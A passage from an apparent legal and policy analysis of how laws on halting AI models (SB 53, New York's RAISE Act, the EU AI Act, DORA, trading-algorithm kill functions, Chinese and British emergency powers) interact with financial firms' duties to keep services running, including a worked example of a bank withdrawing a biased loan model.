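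Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them. Its successor, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 and does not require a shutdown capability. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. Zhang and colleagues note that developers must report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is very similar and also doesn't require a shutdown capability, but it sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents.

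SB 53 could still require a halt indirectly, because a developer that promises in its framework to withdraw a model under certain conditions has to keep that promise. This gives developers a reason to promise less. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause the development of models if its safety measures were inadequate, citing collective action problems. The penalties are also small. The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million, about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. New York's penalties can reach $3 million for a repeat violation.

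### The duties to keep running

Banks and other financial firms have the most detailed continuity duties. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires them to plan for failures of the technology they use, test those plans and report major incidents. They also need a tested plan for leaving any supplier whose service supports an important function. Shelby points out that an AI system supporting a financial service is ordinary technology under DORA, so these duties already apply to it.

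British rules require a firm to list its important business services and set an impact tolerance for each, meaning the greatest disruption it could accept. The firm must be able to stay within that tolerance in a severe but plausible emergency. For example, a bank might decide that customers can't go more than four hours without a way to block a stolen card. A staffed phone line that can handle the calls would meet that limit, even if the bank's AI assistant stayed offline for longer.

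A single bank can't do much about a supplier that the whole industry depends on, so both jurisdictions also supervise critical suppliers directly. The first EU list, from November 2025, named 19 companies. It included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all sell access to AI models. Anthropic and OpenAI were not on the list. In Britain, the Treasury decides which suppliers are critical, and in July 2026 Shelby still described the designation of major AI and cloud companies as something commentators expected.

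Designation doesn't guarantee that a particular model stays available. EU supervisors can inspect a critical supplier and recommend changes. If the supplier doesn't deal with the risks, national authorities can, as a last resort, make banks stop using its service, but they must first give the banks time to carry out their exit plans. DORA therefore includes its own way to halt the use of a service, but it would be far too slow for a model that is harming people today.

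### Shelby's case that the laws are not joined

Shelby argues that these two bodies of law have developed separately. AI rules cover whether a system is safe, fair and well documented, while resilience rules cover whether a service survives a failure. Different departments handle them. At a bank, data scientists and model-risk teams check a loan model for bias, an operations team plans for outages, and the two groups rarely share a list of what the bank uses. A model can therefore pass every check even though no one has planned what to do if it becomes unavailable.

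The proposed remedy is for firms to use their existing continuity arrangements. A firm first lists every AI component that each important service relies on, including those hidden in purchased software. It then sorts the components into four tiers by how important they are and how easily they can be replaced.

| Tier | How critical? | Can the service continue without the model? | What the firm does |
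|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Highly | No | Informs the board, plans an exit and works to make the model replaceable |
| 2 | Highly | Yes, with another model or in a reduced form | Rehearses the fallback |
| 3 | Less | No | Makes sure that the model doesn't spread into critical services |
| 4 | Less | Yes, with another model | Monitors it normally |

In one of Shelby's examples, a bank replaces the fixed rules that flag suspicious payments with a machine-learning model. The model belongs in tier 1 if the bank discards the old rules and in tier 2 if it keeps them up to date, so the bank can change the tier by paying to maintain the rules, without changing the model. In another example, one supplier's model supports several minor tools and a customer assistant. Even if no single use is critical, losing them all at once would be, so Shelby wants firms to also assess the supplier as a whole.

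Shelby also wants impact tolerances to cover wrong answers. The bank with the four-hour limit for blocking cards could add a second limit, allowing the assistant to falsely claim to have blocked a card in at most one in 1,000 card-blocking conversations. Once the bank saw from its records that errors had passed the limit, it would treat the assistant as offline and send customers to the phone line.

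The proposal is sensible, but the laws are less separate than Shelby suggests. DORA's exit plans must allow for a supplier whose quality deteriorates as well as one that fails. British firms may add other measures to the time limit in an impact tolerance, so they could set a limit on errors under existing law. The AI Act also lets banks meet their duty to monitor high-risk systems by following the governance rules in financial law, though this doesn't appear to remove the duty to suspend. A bank's financial supervisor will normally enforce the AI Act's high-risk rules against it, so the same authority can ask about bias in a system and about backlogs.

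The law mostly doesn't require firms to consider together the ability to stop a model and the need for continuity. Shelby may well be right that many firms don't, but gives no data on how many.

### One loan service under both sets of rules

Suppose that in January 2028 the bank lends in both Ireland and Britain. It receives 600 loan applications every working day, and a system built on a rented model decides them. The bank's impact tolerance is a maximum wait of five working days for a decision. On Monday the provider discovers that its model gives lower scores to applicants with foreign names, and withdraws it.

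| Stage | To stop safely | To keep lending | What the bank needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hour | End all automated decisions without leaving any loan half paid | Send applications to a fallback | A stop procedure that completes or cancels each payout |
| First day | Tell the authorities about the risk to applicants | Report the disruption if it counts as a major incident | One set of records for both reports |
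| Following weeks | Keep the biased system off, even if the queue grows | Decide each application within five working days | Trained underwriters and a simple scorecard |
| Restart | Check the replacement for the same bias | Check that it can handle 600 applications a day | Test applications that differ only in the name |

Without the model, the bank's 20 underwriters can each decide 15 applications a day, or 300 in total, and the queue grows by 300 a day. After five days it contains 1,500 applications, which is five days' work, so anyone who applies after that will wait too long. If the bank has kept a simple scorecard that can settle half the applications, the underwriters can handle the rest and no queue forms. The bank can then leave the model off for as long as it likes and satisfy both sets of rules.

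Without it, the duties conflict in the second week. The provider might offer an earlier version of the model as a stopgap, but if that version has the same bias, the bank must suspend it too, however long the queue is. Under British guidance, too, a firm should generally not stay within its impact tolerance if doing so would break another rule or increase the risk of harm to its customers. So the bank should keep the model off and miss its target. It will still have to explain to its supervisor why it couldn't meet the target without the model, since a supplier's withdrawal is plausible enough that the bank should have prepared for it.

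A second conflict concerns the provider. DORA requires a bank's contracts for important functions to include a transition period in which a departing supplier continues the service while the bank moves elsewhere. A provider that withdraws a biased model before that period ends may breach the contract, but continuing to supply it prolongs the discrimination. The bank and the provider could avoid this by agreeing that another model, tested for the same bias, counts as continued service. They would also need to agree on what happens if no such model exists.

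Stopping a fraud model is harder than stopping a lending model, because the bank has to decide about each payment within seconds, too fast for people to take over. If the fraud model misbehaves, the bank can use its old rules, hold every payment or let every payment through. The AI Act's high-risk category for credit excludes fraud detection, so the bank may have no duty under the Act to suspend the model. The duty to stop is clearest for loans, where customers can wait a few days, and weaker for payments, where a sudden stop does more damage. This reduces the number of legal conflicts but leaves the bank with less guidance in the most difficult case.

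The AI Act also gives deployers a perverse incentive to monitor less, because their duty to suspend a system begins when they have "reason to consider" that there is a risk. A bank that tests its loan system every week will find such reasons sooner than one that rarely tests. The Act partly counters this by requiring monitoring, but a bank that sets a numerical limit on errors, as Shelby proposes, creates a written record of when it should have stopped the system, which may discourage it from setting one. Supervisors could encourage such limits by treating a prompt halt as evidence of good management.

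### Trading algorithms

EU rules for automated trading require both a way to stop and continuity. Since 2018, firms that trade by algorithm have needed a "kill functionality" to immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders. They must be able to tell which algorithm and which trader each order came from, so they can stop one without stopping the rest. Their monitoring must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem.

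The same regulation requires a continuity plan that includes a policy for using the kill function. The plan must also cover how the firm will manage its remaining orders and positions once the algorithm is off, because cancelling orders doesn't undo completed trades. A firm that has bought $50 million of shares by mistake still owns them and has to decide when to sell. Firms must be able to shut an algorithm down without causing disorderly trading, and they must review and test the arrangements every year.

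Some of these firms also have a kind of uptime commitment. Market makers continuously offer to buy and sell, so that other investors can always trade. EU rules require firms that do this by algorithm to sign an agreement with the exchange to make these offers for at least half of its trading hours. The obligation does not apply in exceptional circumstances, including when technical problems prevent the firms from managing their risks. This exception resembles the one that O'Brien and colleagues want in AI providers' uptime commitments.

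A trading firm that halts its own trading bears most of the loss, and other firms can usually still trade. The comparison with AI providers is limited because a provider's customers bear much of the loss when it stops a model. In that respect, the provider resembles an exchange. EU exchanges must be able to pause trading when prices move wildly, and must also plan to resume within about two hours of a technical disruption. A two-hour limit would be a bad rule for repairing a misbehaving model, because nobody can promise to find the cause that fast. But a provider could promise to have a tested older model running within two hours and take as long as it needs to repair the new one.

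### Government emergency powers

China's main rules for public AI services, from 2023, require companies to provide a safe, stable and continuous service. They also require companies to promptly stop a model from generating illegal content, and to limit or suspend service to users who break the law. The rules don't specify which duty takes priority, but China's regulators have mostly been concerned with content, so a company would be unwise to keep a model running for the sake of stability after regulators complained about its answers.

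China has since added AI to its general emergency system. The national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, and nonbinding guidelines for generative AI followed in September. According to Zhang and colleagues, the guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and divide the handling of incidents into the same four phases that China uses for natural disasters: preparation, monitoring, response and recovery. Zhang and colleagues consider the preparation phase underdeveloped. They want regulators to make developers of advanced models test for dangerous abilities and decide in advance what they will do if they find them.

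The response to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, shows how China may use its powers. The agent spread quickly through Chinese companies and local governments in early 2026. China's computer emergency centre warned that the agent might misunderstand an instruction and delete important emails or data. Central regulators restricted its use at state-owned enterprises and government agencies. They didn't need the developer's help, because the state could give orders to the organisations running the agent.

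In Britain, a group of MPs from several parties proposed a much broader power. *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* would have allowed regulations giving a minister the power to shut down data centres, or particular AI systems in them, during an AI emergency. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had contributed to a compromise of important networks and that this posed a catastrophic risk. Data centres would have to install the necessary equipment and hold regular drills, and they would have to complete a review before restarting. The minister would report to Parliament within seven days.

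The amendment counts large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure as a catastrophic risk, but shutting down a data centre could itself cause such disruption, because hospitals and banks may run ordinary software in the same building as the AI. The minister could avoid this by stopping only the AI system, but the amendment, unlike SB 1047, doesn't require anyone to weigh the disruption. If officials used the accompanying enforcement powers, the operator or AI provider could ask the High Court to cancel the measure or award compensation, but the amendment gives their customers no such right.

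Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a version of an AI kill switch in the House of Lords, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. The government rejected the idea in September. The Cabinet Office said Britain "cannot simply turn AI off", according to Lloyd's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026). Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which draws on a BBC report, says the government rejected it because blocking a dangerous model in Britain achieves little if the model is still available elsewhere.

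That argument is good if the danger is an attack from abroad, since a hacker could use a model running in another country. It is weaker if the danger is a model misleading British bank customers or giving British hospitals the wrong drug doses. Cutting off British access would stop that harm, wherever the servers are. But the minister would need a power over the service, such as the power to give orders to the provider or the banks, because a switch on British data centres might not reach a service hosted abroad.

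On 19 October the government proposed its own amendment. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, it would help officials understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, with detailed rules to follow later. In the opinion piece *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) objects that the amendment would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. Such tests might reveal a fault like the loan model's bias before the provider noticed it, but the government would still need another power, or the provider's agreement, to have the model switched off.
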